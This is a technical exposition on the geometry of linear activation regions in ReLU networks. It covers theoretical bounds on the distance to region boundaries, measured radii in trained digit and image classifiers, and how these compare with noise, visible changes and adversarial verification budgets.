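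A network can have a vast number of regions even if the volume of their boundaries grows only linearly. Hanin and Rolnick estimate heuristically that a network with N neurons and d inputs has about N^d regions. If N^d equal cubes fill a cube of side 1, each has side 1/N.

### From boundary volume to distance

A tube argument turns a bound on boundary volume into a bound on the distance from an input to the nearest boundary. The tube of radius ε around the boundaries is the set of points within ε of one of them. If an input is chosen uniformly at random from a region K of the input space, the probability that it is within ε of a boundary is the fraction of K's volume that lies in the tube.

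The tube extends a distance ε on both sides of each boundary, so its volume is at most about 2ε times the boundary volume. Where boundaries meet, it can need some extra volume, which Hanin and Rolnick bound separately. Since the boundary volume grows no faster than N, there is a constant C for which

probability that the distance is at most ε ≤ CNε

Now choose ε = 1/(2CN). At least half of the probability then belongs to inputs farther than ε from any boundary. Distances cannot be negative, so the mean distance is at least half of ε:

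mean distance ≥ 1/(4CN)

In the model with independent gates, C is 0.798, and this argument guarantees a mean of at least 0.31/N. The actual mean is 1.25/N, about four times as large, but the argument holds no matter how the gates depend on one another.

Written with the two constants, Hanin and Rolnick's Corollary 5 is, for ReLU networks,

mean distance ≥ c / (C_bias · C_grad · N)

The theory also covers other piecewise linear activation functions, which can have several breakpoints (points where the slope changes), while ReLU has one. An early version of *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* puts the number of breakpoints, T, in the numerator of this bound, along with the volume of K. A later version states Corollary 5 for ReLU only and drops both factors, but Corollary 8, its counterpart for general activations, still has T in the numerator. This looks like a mistake, because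 every breakpoint adds boundaries and the paper's bound on boundary volume is multiplied by T, so the tube argument puts T in the denominator. The position of T makes no difference for ReLU, where T is 1.

The constants can make the bound very weak. In their experiments, Hanin and Rolnick drew the initial biases from a normal distribution with variance 10⁻⁶, whose density peaks at about 400, which makes the bound about 400 times lower than with a peak density of 1. The measured distances did not fall by a similar factor, because the exact formula averages the bias density over the random weights, while the bound uses the peak density everywhere. The 1/N pattern in those experiments therefore supports the scaling, but the bound does not explain why the measured constant is close to 1.

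### What the theorem leaves open for a single image

The theorem gives a lower bound, so it limits how fast regions can shrink but doesn't prove that they do. Hanin and Rolnick also prove that, for randomly initialised ReLU networks, boundary volume grows at least in proportion to N, but this doesn't rule out large regions, because many boundaries could lie close together. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (Tiwari and Konidaris, 2023) describes the distance as bounded above and below by a constant over N, but the tube argument gives only the lower bound. The evidence that regions do shrink comes from the model with independent gates and from measurements.

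The bound also applies to an average over random inputs and random networks. For one trained network and one image, the nearest boundary can be arbitrarily close. The tube argument limits the share of inputs, by volume, that are very close to a boundary. But photographs and handwritten digits take up practically none of the volume of their input space, so a network could in principle have a boundary near all of them without violating the bound. One therefore has to compute the radius for a particular image.

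Tiwari and Konidaris address the problem of volume by assuming that the data lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Their example is portraits, which vary in a limited number of ways, such as painting style and the shape of the nose. They prove that for a randomly initialised network and a random point on the manifold, the mean distance to a boundary, measured along the manifold, is again at least a constant divided by N. The constant now also depends on the manifold's curvature and dimension, and they do not estimate it.

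The model with independent gates gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose that a 784-pixel image can change in only ten dimensions and that the manifold is nearly flat around it. Only the part of each gradient along those ten dimensions matters, and its average length is about 0.11. With 3,072 units, the nearest boundary along the manifold is then about 0.0037 away, nine times the ordinary radius. Considering only realistic changes therefore makes the region look larger, but the distance to the boundary still falls as 1/N.

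These results are for random initialisation. The exact formula also applies after training if the trained parameters still have probability densities, but then nobody knows the gradient lengths and bias densities in advance. Hanin and Rolnick say their theory strongly suggests, but does not formally prove, similar scaling after training.

### Local complexity

*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) adapts the boundary formula to one trained network and its data. Patel and Montúfar keep the trained weights and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every bias. The boundary density at x is the expected boundary volume in a tiny ball around x, divided by the ball's volume. Local complexity is this density averaged over the data distribution.

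In a fixed network, a tiny ball around an input contains either no boundary or one very close boundary, so the boundary density would be zero at almost every input. Adding noise spreads each boundary over nearby positions. Patel and Montúfar's formula is the same sum as Hanin and Rolnick's, but ρ is now a normal density of width σ around the trained bias. A unit contributes a lot if its gradient is large and its pre-activation is within a few σ of zero. In the worked example with σ = 0.1, u₁ accounts for about 98% of the boundary density at (1.0, 0.6) and also sets the radius there.

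Two networks that compute the same function with the same activation regions can have different local complexities. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes neither the function nor the regions, but noise of the same size then moves the unit's boundary only half as far. The unit's contribution to local complexity therefore changes as if σ had been halved.

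#### Low-dimensional features

Patel and Montúfar relate boundary density to the dimension of a layer's representation. Near an input x, a layer's pre-activations are an affine function of x. The rank of the matrix of their derivatives is the number of independent directions in which they can change, and the local rank is the average of this number over the data. If a layer's local rank is 10, only about ten independent small changes to a typical image affect the layer.

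The rows of that matrix are the units' gradients, which links the matrix to boundary density. For a layer with n units, a matrix of rank r and a largest singular value of s (the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector), the gradients' lengths sum to at most s√(nr). A lower rank therefore lowers the upper limit on the layer's boundary density, provided that s does not grow. Patel and Montúfar prove a bound that likewise grows with the square root of each layer's local rank. They also prove an approximate converse, in which low local complexity limits the number of directions to which a layer responds strongly.

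Low rank alone, however, does not guarantee a larger radius. Moving in a direction that does not affect a layer's pre-activations switches none of its gates, so the region can be very long in that direction. But the radius is the distance to the nearest boundary in any direction, and that boundary can be just as close as before if the gradients keep their lengths.

#### Total variation

Patel and Montúfar also prove a lower bound on local complexity that rises with total variation, which they define as the average length of the output's gradient over the data. For a single output, this gradient is the matrix A of the exact affine explanation, so total variation measures how large the explanations' coefficients are on average.

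The proof uses the chain rule to show that the output's gradient can be no longer than the combined gradients of one layer's units times the steepness of the later layers. If the output is steep around the data and the later layers are not steep enough to explain this, some units must have long gradients, which mean dense boundaries. Conversely, sparse boundaries suggest that the function is flat around the data, which makes it harder for an attacker to change the output by following the gradient.

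The bound has correction terms that can cancel it completely. If every pre-activation is far from zero throughout the data, the network computes a single affine function there, which can be arbitrarily steep even though local complexity is nearly zero. Patel and Montúfar report that local complexity and total variation can interact during training in more complex ways than the bound describes. They also bound local complexity by the size of the weights, which suggests that penalising large weights may reduce the density of boundaries.

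### Batch normalisation moves boundaries towards the data

The model with independent gates assumes that pre-activations are centred on zero, but in an ordinary network they need not be. Suppose a unit's pre-activations over the data are normal with mean m and standard deviation s. Their density at zero is then e^(−m²/(2s²)) times what it would be with mean zero. If m is 2s, this factor is 0.135. If this factor applied to every unit, the mean radius would be about 9.3/N instead of 1.25/N.

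Batch normalisation removes this offset. During training, the network processes a small batch of examples at a time. For each unit, the method subtracts the batch mean μ of the pre-activation z and divides by the batch standard deviation s. It then multiplies the result by a learned number γ and adds a learned number β, which start at 1 and 0. The ReLU therefore receives

γ(z − μ)/s + β

and the gate switches where z = μ − (β/γ)s.

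With β = 0, the boundary is where z equals its batch mean. Since z is an affine function of the layer's input, it takes its mean value at the centroid, the mean of the batch's inputs to that layer. Every hyperplane of the layer therefore passes through the centroid. The unit's original bias has no influence, because it shifts z and μ equally. The centring moves the boundary, while dividing by s leaves distances to it unchanged because it scales the pre-activation and its gradient in the same proportion.

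Balestriero and Baraniuk described this geometry in 2022. They proved that subtracting the batch mean minimises the total squared distance between the batch and the layer's hyperplanes, according to Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*. This follows because the mean of a set of values minimises the sum of squared differences from them. Balestriero and Baraniuk also observed that the boundaries concentrate near the data in randomly initialised networks.

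However, the centroid is an average of many images and may resemble none of them, so a hyperplane through it can still be far from every image. Batch normalisation makes it more likely, but not certain, that a gate is close to switching at a given image.

Balestriero and Baraniuk's result covers γ = 1 and β = 0, but training changes both. Qi and colleagues extend the analysis to learned values. Each hyperplane then shifts away from the centroid by −β/γ times the spread of the batch along the unit's weight vector. They also count exactly how many regions a layer creates in a small ℓ∞ ball, which they call a window. Provided that the hyperplanes are in general position, which excludes coincidences such as three lines meeting in one point, the number is

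1 + the number of hyperplanes that cut the window + the number of their intersections inside it

Two lines through a square window divide it into four regions if they cross inside it and three if they cross outside it. The window starts as one region, each line adds one, and a crossing inside the window adds one more.

A batch-normalised unit's hyperplane cuts a window of radius r centred on the centroid when its ℓ∞ distance from the centroid is less than r. That distance depends on β/γ and the spread of the batch, so Qi and colleagues can bound the number of regions from below, whatever the biases are and wherever the batch lies. Without batch normalisation, the best such bound is 1, because for any weights and any batch, some choice of biases puts every hyperplane outside the window. The bound for batch-normalised networks weakens if training makes |β/γ| large.

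The count extends to deeper layers. If the earlier layers act as a single affine map on a region of the input space, the next layer's hyperplanes divide that region into as many pieces as they divide its image under the map, even if the map flattens some dimensions.

Qi and colleagues prove that batch normalisation creates more regions near the data, on average, if it increases the average numbers of both cuts and intersections. They test these two conditions by experiment. In trained networks, hyperplanes cut windows more often with batch normalisation. In two dimensions, where they could list all the regions, most of the additional regions came from intersections.

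After training, batch normalisation uses running averages instead of batch statistics, which makes it equivalent to changing the weights and biases. It therefore affects where the boundaries end up after training, but the same network without it could have the same boundaries.

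## Region sizes measured in trained networks

Most researchers who have computed radii in trained networks used MNIST digits and fully connected networks small enough for exact results.

### Radii in digit classifiers

In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on MNIST to test accuracies of 95 to 98%. Throughout training, they measured the distance to the nearest region boundary from 10,000 random images whose pixels had the same means and variances as MNIST's. The mean distance, averaged over 12 runs, stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of hidden units. Real training and test images gave similar distances.

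Individual distances varied far more than the averages, spanning many orders of magnitude in a network with four layers of 16 units. Hanin and Rolnick suspect that the short distances come from many small regions. But the model with independent gates produces a similar spread without any special group of small regions. Among 10,000 draws from an exponential distribution, the smallest is typically about a ten-thousandth of the mean and the largest about ten times the mean.

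Lee and colleagues published percentiles of the region radius around the 10,000 MNIST test images. Their ordinary network, trained without their method for enlarging regions, has four hidden layers of 300 units and an accuracy of 98%. The table compares its radii, for pixel values between 0 and 1, with those of an exponential distribution that has the same median.

| | ℓ2 radius, measured | ℓ2 radius, exponential | ℓ1 radius, measured | ℓ1 radius, exponential |
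|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.0003 | 0.00025 | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |
| Median | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0053 | 0.0053 |
| 75th percentile | 0.0013 | 0.0012 | 0.0106 | 0.0106 |
| Largest of 10,000 | 0.0091 | about 0.008 | 0.0866 | about 0.075 |

The fit is surprisingly good for a model that treats every gate as independent. It also suggests that the images with tiny radii arise by chance rather than forming a separate, abnormal group. With 1,200 gates that could each be the first to switch, some images will have one that is very close to switching.

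These numbers are also consistent with the 1/N rule. An exponential distribution with a median of 0.0006 has a mean of about 0.00087, or 1.04/N for N = 1,200 units, which is within Hanin and Rolnick's range.

However, the result depends on the pixel scale. Lee and colleagues trained the network on pixels rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, then multiplied the distances by 0.3081 to convert them back. On the training scale, the mean radius is about 3.4/N, almost three times the 1.25/N that the independent-gates model predicts. Hanin and Rolnick do not give their pixel scale in the main text. If they also rescaled pixels this way, Lee and colleagues' regions are more than twice as wide as the top of the range. The rule therefore gives the right order of magnitude, but the constant remains uncertain.

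The median ℓ1 radius is about nine times the median ℓ2 radius. The ratio would be 1 if each unit's gradient depended on a single pixel, and 28 if all 784 pixels mattered equally. Gradients with independent, normally distributed entries would give a ratio between 8 and 9, so the gradients here seem to be spread unevenly over many pixels. If their entries were normally distributed, the ℓ∞ radius would be about 22 times smaller than the ℓ2 radius, or roughly 0.00003. This is an estimate, because Lee and colleagues report only ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii for this network. Images rank almost the same by ℓ1 radius as by ℓ2 radius, with a rank correlation of at least 0.98.

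The 10,000 test images lie in 10,000 different regions, so no two images share an exact formula. The radii are more informative than this count, which is already at its maximum and would be the same if the regions were smaller.

Lee and colleagues also measured a recurrent network, which applies the same weights at each step of a sequence. The network is 98% accurate at identifying which of nine people is speaking in recordings of Japanese vowels. It uses leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative pre-activations by a small number instead of by zero, so each gate still has two states. The median ℓ2 radius is 0.000061, with quartiles of 0.000023 and 0.000113.

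This is about a tenth of the digit network's median radius, but the recurrent network has more gates. Each of its 512 hidden units has one gate per time step, and the recordings last 7 to 29 steps, so it has about 3,600 to 14,800 gates, depending on the recording. If the radii are again exponentially distributed, their mean is between 0.3/N and 1.3/N, depending on the length of the recording. The agreement may be partly luck, because Lee and colleagues did not rescale these inputs, whose units are unrelated to pixel brightness.

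### Narrow regions that extend a long way

Zhang and Wu measured how far regions extend in a larger digit classifier, with three layers of 1,024 units. Their measure, distortion, is the distance from a test image to the farthest point in its region at which some digit's probability is highest. They also counted how many different digits the network predicts within the region. The table gives averages over 1,000 test images, with pixel values between −1 and 1.

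| Training method | Learning rate | Distortion | Classes predicted in one region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.001 | 26.35 | 1.116 |
| Ordinary | 0.0001 | 23.81 | 8.766 |
| Batch normalisation | 0.001 | 14.90 | 1.083 |
| Batch normalisation | 0.0001 | 7.61 | 2.622 |
| Dropout | 0.001 | 25.28 | 1.012 |
| Dropout | 0.0001 | 25.41 | 1.048 |

The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and dropout randomly switches off units during training. All six networks are between 97.5% and 98.3% accurate, so accuracy is a poor predictor of the size of a network's regions.

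A distance of 25 is almost half the longest possible distance between two images, which is 56, from completely black to completely white. For a network of this size, the model with independent gates predicts a mean radius of about 0.0004, roughly 60,000 times smaller than 25.

Both can be true because one close boundary is enough to make the radius small, while the distortion shows how far the region extends in a favourable direction. Similarly, in a sheet of paper 30 centimetres long and a tenth of a millimetre thick, no point is more than a twentieth of a millimetre from the surface.

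Activation regions can be like this because an image has so many dimensions. In 784 dimensions, a path can run parallel to as many as 783 hyperplanes at once, getting no closer to any of them. Suppose a path runs parallel to the 700 hyperplanes nearest to the image. In the model with independent gates, each of the other 2,372 hyperplanes is at least 0.29 from the image, about 700 times the mean radius. The path can also lead away from many of these and so never meet them.

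Regions can also be long even when 10,000 images lie in 10,000 different regions. Two images share a region only if the straight line between them crosses no boundary. Only a tiny share of directions avoid every nearby boundary, and the direction from one digit to another is unlikely to be one of them.

The exact formula for one image can also apply to images that the network classifies differently. With ordinary training at the lower learning rate, a single region contains points that the network assigns to an average of 8.8 of the ten digits. Zhang and Wu think this contradicts Hanin and Rolnick's suggestion that two points in the same region are unlikely to be classified differently. But Hanin and Rolnick were discussing inputs closer together than the typical distance to a boundary, while Zhang and Wu's points can be 25 units apart, so the finding does not show that nearby inputs in a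 region often get different classes.

The class count depends on how quickly the class scores change inside the region as well as on the region's size, so it is not a measure of size. When Zhang and Wu lowered the learning rate for the ordinary network, the count rose from 1.1 to 8.8, although the distortion fell slightly.

### Effects of batch normalisation, dropout and learning rate

Batch normalisation makes regions smaller on both of Zhang and Wu's measures. Their networks with batch normalisation had the smallest inradii, and the distortion fell by almost half at the higher learning rate and by two thirds at the lower one. This agrees with Qi and colleagues, who found more frequent window cuts with batch normalisation in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and TinyImageNet (photographs in more varied classes).

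Zhang and Wu's measurements of angles suggest why the regions also become shorter. They found that the hyperplanes around an image were closer to perpendicular to each other with batch normalisation. Hyperplanes that face similar directions bound a region in only a few directions, so the same number facing many different directions leaves fewer long paths within it.

Dropout had the opposite effect on the angles and hardly changed the distortion. Its main effect on inradii was to narrow the regions at the border between two classes. A higher learning rate made inradii more variable, though less so with batch normalisation.

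Zhang and Wu also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with 12,512 hidden units and accuracies around 69%. The distortion was 27.1 with ordinary training, 20.9 with batch normalisation and 25.3 with dropout. These regions are shorter relative to the space of possible images, because the longest distance between two CIFAR-10 images is about 111 on this scale. Batch normalisation again shortened the regions, but it raised the average number of classes in a region from 7.8 to almost 10, after lowering it in the digit networks. In the CIFAR-10 networks, dropout lowered the average to 2.9.

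### Changes during training

Hanin and Rolnick found that the mean distance to a region boundary increased quickly early in training and then decreased more slowly. Consistent with this, the number of regions along lines through the origin and a training image started close to N, fell slightly and then rose, staying within a small factor of N through 20 epochs (passes through the training data).

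They also counted every region in part of a plane through three training images, one each of the digits 0, 1 and 2. A network with three layers of 64 units had about 40,000 regions there, close to the square of its total number of units (192² = 36,864).

Hanin and Rolnick speculate that the network first learns simple patterns, which needs few boundaries, and later fits individual examples, which needs more. If they are right, networks that have to memorise wrong labels should have more regions around the training images.

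Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues provide a partial test in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022). They replaced between 20% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, then trained two networks until both fitted every training label. The networks were VGG8, an eight-layer convolutional network, and ResNet18, an 18-layer network with shortcuts that carry signals past groups of layers.

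They then counted regions along 1,024 closed paths near training images. Each path connects copies of an image shifted by a few pixels. At each step, their algorithm computes how far the current region extends along the path, moves just beyond the boundary and repeats. It finds all regions longer than a minimum step of 10⁻⁶, and about 2% of the regions it found were no longer than that. Earlier researchers had compared gating patterns at evenly spaced points, which misses any region that fits between two points.

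ResNet18 had more regions when trained on random labels than on correct ones along 78 to 100% of the paths, as the memorisation hypothesis predicts, but VGG8 had fewer along almost every path. Memorisation therefore does not always make regions smaller, at least along these paths.

Gamba and colleagues also compared the trained networks with the same networks before training. After training with correct labels, VGG8 had more regions on every path, and ResNet18 had more on 79% of them. The comparison covered only the start and end of training, so it is consistent with the early expansion that Hanin and Rolnick saw. Adding altered copies of the images to the training data gave ResNet18 more regions on 97% of the paths, while the effect on VGG8 varied greatly between runs.

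### Are regions larger near data?

Researchers disagree about whether regions are larger around real images than elsewhere. According to Zhang and Wu, Novak and colleagues found in 2018 that they are. Zhang and Wu themselves found larger inradii in regions containing test images than in regions at the border between two classes, which points the same way. Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, report the opposite, with more regions near training images than near random ones. Hanin and Rolnick found little difference.

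Part of the disagreement comes from what each group compared with real images. Zhang and Wu blended each test image with the average image of another class until the predicted class was about to change, then measured the region containing the blend. Their result shows that regions are wider at real images than at class borders, where the network may need more linear pieces to shape the border, but it doesn't show that regions are wider at real images than at random ones. They also measured the inradius, which can be large even when the image is close to the region's boundary.

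Zhu and colleagues used a simpler task, telling 0 from 4 in images averaged down to 6 by 6 pixels. For each image, they took the ball of inputs within a distance of 0.4 and calculated how far each pre-activation could move inside it. If C gates might switch, the ball intersects at most 2^C regions. They averaged this upper bound over 1,000 images of each kind.

These bounds are an imperfect measure of region size. Each additional gate that might switch doubles the bound, even if the real number of regions grows much less, so a few images with many uncertain gates can dominate the average. The bound is exact for images with no uncertain gates, because the whole ball lies in one region. Zhu and colleagues counted these images separately. The bounds they computed fell during the first few epochs and then rose, while the mean distance to a boundary rose and then fell, in line with Hanin and Rolnick's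 results.

The other problem is brightness, because distances to boundaries tend to grow with the root mean square of the pixels. Biases weaken this effect but need not remove it. Zhu and colleagues use two sets of random images. One draws each pixel uniformly between 0 and 255, which gives a root mean square of about 147. For MNIST images it is about 85, and averaging neighbouring pixels can only lower it. Brightness alone would therefore lead Zhu and colleagues to find fewer regions around these random images than around real ones. The other set draws each pixel uniformly between its lowest and highest values in the training images, which may also make the images brighter than real digits.

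Hanin and Rolnick avoided most of this problem by giving their random images the same pixel means and variances as MNIST. They found similar distances for random and real images, which makes brightness a plausible explanation for much of the difference that Zhu and colleagues found. But the two groups also used different networks and measures, so settling the question would require a test with matched brightness on the same network.

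The paths that Gamba and colleagues studied all run close to real images, so they cannot show whether regions are larger near data than far from it. The evidence that regions are generally larger near data is therefore weak. There is stronger evidence for the narrower claim that regions are wider around digits than at the borders between classes.

### Larger image networks

Exact radii are available mainly for small networks, but region counts extend the evidence to larger ones. Gamba and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. They counted regions along paths and did not measure radii. The median count rose steadily with width, which supports the prediction that more units mean shorter regions, in this case for convolutional networks with shortcuts.

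Lee and colleagues also trained an 18-layer residual network on 299 by 299 pixel colour photographs, but did not compute its exact radii because that would have taken too much computation. The network has roughly 4 million ReLU units at that image size. If the 1/N rule holds for it, the mean ℓ2 radius is between about 0.0000001 and 0.0000004. This estimate is a long extrapolation from small fully connected networks. Units in a convolutional layer share weights and respond only to patches of the image, so their gates may be far from independent, which would make the radius larger than the rule predicts.

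## Region size compared with meaningful input changes

Lee and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network has a median ℓ2 radius of 0.0006. Whether that is small depends on the changes an explanation needs to cover. The relevant change might be one step of the image format, camera noise, a change that a person would notice, or the most that an attacker may alter. The explanation might also need to hold as far as another real image, or until the network's prediction changes.

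### How the norm affects the comparison

MNIST pixels have 256 grey levels. Lee and colleagues report their radii for pixels between 0 and 1, so adjacent levels differ by 1/255, or about 0.0039. The table lists the size of several input changes in each norm, and the ratio of each ℓ2 size to the median ℓ2 radius.

| Change to a 784-pixel image | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 size in median radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
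| One pixel by one grey level | 0.0039 | 0.0039 | 0.0039 | 6.5 |
| Every pixel by one grey level | 3.07 | 0.11 | 0.0039 | 180 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,700 |
| Every pixel by 8/256 | 24.5 | 0.875 | 0.031 | 1,500 |
| Every pixel by 0.1 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 4,700 |
| Median radius, for comparison | 0.0053 | 0.0006 | about 0.00003 | 1 |

Which of two input changes is larger can depend on the norm. Turning one black pixel white is 32 times as large in ℓ∞ as changing every pixel by 8/256, but about 25 times smaller in ℓ1. In ℓ2 the two are nearly equal. A person would easily spot a white dot on a black background, but would probably miss the small change to every pixel.

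The choice of norm also affects how a change compares with a radius. A change of one grey level in one pixel is smaller than the median ℓ1 radius but 6.5 times the median ℓ2 radius. The ℓ1 comparison is the informative one here because the corners of an ℓ1 ball are single-pixel changes, so the ℓ1 radius is the size of the smallest single-pixel change that reaches a boundary. Reaching a boundary at the ℓ2 radius takes a coordinated change to many pixels.

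In general, a change that is smaller than the radius in at least one norm cannot switch a gate, even if it is larger than the radius in other norms.

### Whether a region contains any other possible image

For at least half of the test images, this network's activation region contains other possible images, although a radius of 0.0006 might suggest otherwise. At the median image, changing any single pixel by one level switches no gate. Each of the 784 pixels can move by one level in at least one direction, so the region contains at least 784 other possible images.

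At the lower quartile, the ℓ1 radius is 0.0022, so there is at least one pixel where a one-level change switches a gate. If ℓ1 radii follow the exponential distribution that fitted them well, about 40% of images have such a pixel. Most other single-pixel changes of one level still switch no gates. If the nearest unit's gradient has normally distributed entries, only about 50 of the 1,568 possible one-level steps would switch that unit's gate at the lower quartile.

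These figures ignore the limits on pixel values. The step that switches the gate may require making a black pixel darker, which is impossible. Croce and colleagues found that accounting for these limits raised their guaranteed distances by 20% on average.

Changing all 784 pixels by one level moves the image 0.11 in ℓ2, about 180 times the median radius, but doesn't always move it out of its region. If gates are modeled as independent, the mean distance to the region's boundary in a random direction is about 70 times the mean radius, or 0.06 for this network. Under the same assumption, moving every pixel up or down by one level at random switches about 1.8 gates on average, and about one such change in six switches none.

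Black pixels cannot move down, so many of those changes are impossible. Suppose instead that only 150 grey pixels move, each up or down by one level. The change has length 0.048 and switches no gate about 45% of the time. There are 2¹⁵⁰ such changes, or about 10⁴⁵, so by this estimate a typical region contains more than 10⁴⁴ possible images, which would all look the same to a person. The estimate is rough because it assumes independent gates and gradients spread evenly over the pixels.

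The suspicion may be more accurate for large image networks. For the 18-layer network that Lee and colleagues trained on colour photographs, the mean reach in a random direction would be about 1,300 times the radius that the 1/N rule predicts. Changing one colour value by one level would switch roughly 8 to 30 gates. The true number of gates switched could be much lower, because changing one pixel doesn't affect most units in the early convolutional layers.

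### Noise and changes that people notice

Rounding a pixel's brightness to one of 256 levels introduces an error of up to half a level. If every pixel has such an error, their combined ℓ2 norm is about 0.032, roughly 50 times the median radius for the digit network. Under the model with independent gates, these errors would switch at least one gate about 40% of the time. The exact formula for an image can therefore depend on rounding errors, although fewer pixels have such errors in a digit with a truly black background.

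Camera noise can easily be larger. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel, or 2.5 grey levels, has a length of about 0.28. It would switch four to five gates on average, and would leave every gate unchanged only about 1% of the time.

Predictions can stay the same under much more noise than this. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a test on a small MNIST network with hidden layers of 100 and 20 units. The researchers added normal noise to an image of a 1, drawing 1,000 samples at each of 100 standard deviations between 0 and 1.6. The prediction was very stable around the original image but not around copies they had altered to fool the network. The test used only one original image, but noise at the upper end of that range must switch many gates, even in a network with only 120.

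Whether people will notice a change is harder to express as a distance. Lee and colleagues altered colour photographs by up to 8/256 per colour value and described the results as visually indistinguishable from the originals. Changing every pixel of a digit by 8/256 would move the image about 1,500 times the median radius, and would switch about 14 gates if the signs of the changes were random. An explanation guaranteed only within one region therefore does not cover every image that looks identical to the one it explains.

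### How many gates can switch within an adversarial budget

An adversarial budget is the largest change an attacker may make to an input, usually measured in the ℓ∞ norm. Researchers in neural network verification try to prove that no change within the budget alters the prediction. To do so, they have to know which gates can switch, so their work includes direct counts of these gates.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) calls a unit stably active if its pre-activation stays positive for every allowed perturbation of the input, stably inactive if it stays negative, and unstable otherwise. A stable unit acts as a fixed linear function over these perturbations, so a verifier has to consider two cases only for unstable units.

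Classifying a unit requires the lowest and highest values its pre-activation can take. The quickest way to find them is interval arithmetic, which passes a range of values through the network layer by layer. In the worked example at (1.0, 0.6) with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.13, both first-layer pre-activations can change by up to 0.26, so a₁ lies between 0.34 and 0.86 and a₂ between 0.14 and 0.66. Interval arithmetic then puts u₂ = a₁ + a₂ − 1.5 between −1.02 and 0.02, so its gate appears able to switch.

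In fact, u₂ stays negative everywhere within the budget. Both first-layer gates are stable, so u₂ = 2x₁ − 2.5 throughout, and its highest value is −0.24. Interval arithmetic overestimates this maximum because it lets a₁ and a₂ reach their maximums together, although increasing x₂ raises one and lowers the other. The only unstable unit is u₁. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with interval arithmetic and use slower linear programs only for units that it cannot prove stable.

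In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) counted how many of the 4,804 hidden units in a small convolutional MNIST network were unstable under input perturbations of up to 0.1.

| Layer | Units | Unstable units per image | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 3,136 | 61.14 | 2% |
| Second convolutional | 1,568 | 185.30 | 12% |
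| Fully connected | 100 | 31.73 | 32% |
| Total | 4,804 | 278.17 | 6% |

So about 94% of the gates keep their state however an attacker changes the input within the budget. The bound of Zhu and colleagues doubles with every gate that might switch, so the remaining 278 gates could produce at most 2²⁷⁸, or about 10⁸³, regions, though the real number is surely far smaller.

This network is also unusually stable. Xiao and colleagues trained it on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes, and then removed its small weights and the units that were nearly always stable. Adding a training term that rewards stability lowered the count further, to about 101.

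Ordinary networks probably have far more unstable units. Under the model with independent gates, about 99% of the hyperplanes for Lee and colleagues' digit network lie within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1. This is only a rough estimate, because it uses each unit's local formula far beyond the region where it holds. But it is consistent with how hard ordinary networks are to verify. Croce and colleagues ran the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues on 1,000 images with a budget of 0.1 and a limit of two minutes per image. For an ordinary convolutional network, the verifier took almost 2,000 minutes and gave almost no guarantees.

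The number of units that Tjeng and colleagues could not prove stable also rose with the budget. In one network trained for a budget of 0.1, it rose sharply once the budget passed 0.102. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) reports that the number of unstable units increases steadily with the ℓ2 budget on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Rotations and lighting changes are closer to what happens to real images than an arbitrary change to every pixel. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) covers MNIST digits rotated by up to 2 degrees, with contrast changes of up to 10% and brightness changes of up to 1%. For verification, the researchers divided each range into up to ten parts, giving up to 1,000 combinations per image. Units in later layers were generally more likely than those in earlier layers to stay stable across several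 sets of changes. Xiao and colleagues' counts show the opposite pattern, so which layer has the most unstable units seems to depend on the network and the kind of change.

#### Budgets smaller than one grey level

Verifying ordinary networks is so hard that researchers often use very small perturbation budgets. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses ℓ∞ budgets of 0.005 to 0.03 for fully connected MNIST networks, but only 0.0002 to 0.0012 for fully connected CIFAR-10 networks. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses a budget of 0.00004 for many CIFAR-10 networks, from a fully connected network with 410 units to a residual network with 2.9 million.

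If pixels run from 0 to 1, 0.00004 is about a hundredth of a grey level. No other 8-bit image lies within that distance, so the only other inputs a proof for this budget covers are ones that an 8-bit file cannot store. The budget is far too small to matter in practice, yet it is still slightly larger than the estimated ℓ∞ radius of an activation region in Lee and colleagues' digit network, which has only 1,200 hidden units.

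### The distance to another example

The average ℓ2 distance between two randomly chosen MNIST images is at most about 12. The pixels have an overall standard deviation of 0.3081, so the mean squared distance is at most 2 × 784 × 0.3081², or about 149. A distance of 10 is about 17,000 times the median radius, and a path of that length would cross about 160 boundaries in the model with independent gates.

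The 10,000 test images lie in 10,000 different regions, which is unsurprising because real digits differ from each other by much more than a few grey levels. A region can therefore contain a huge number of possible images without containing a second real one.

### The distance to a different prediction

A classifier predicts the class with the highest score, and its decision boundary is where the highest score is tied. Inside an activation region every score is affine, so the distance to the decision boundary of the local formula is easy to calculate. Let c be the predicted class, f_c its score and w_c the gradient of that score. Then the distance is

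d_D = min (f_c − f_s) / ‖w_c − w_s‖_q

where the minimum is over all other classes s, and q is again the dual of the norm that measures the distance. This has the same form as the radius formula, with the difference between two scores in place of a pre-activation.

Croce and colleagues compare d_D with the radius, which they call d_B, and prove two results:

- If d_D ≤ d_B, then d_D is the exact distance to the network's nearest decision boundary.
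- If d_B ≤ d_D, then the nearest decision boundary is at least d_B away.
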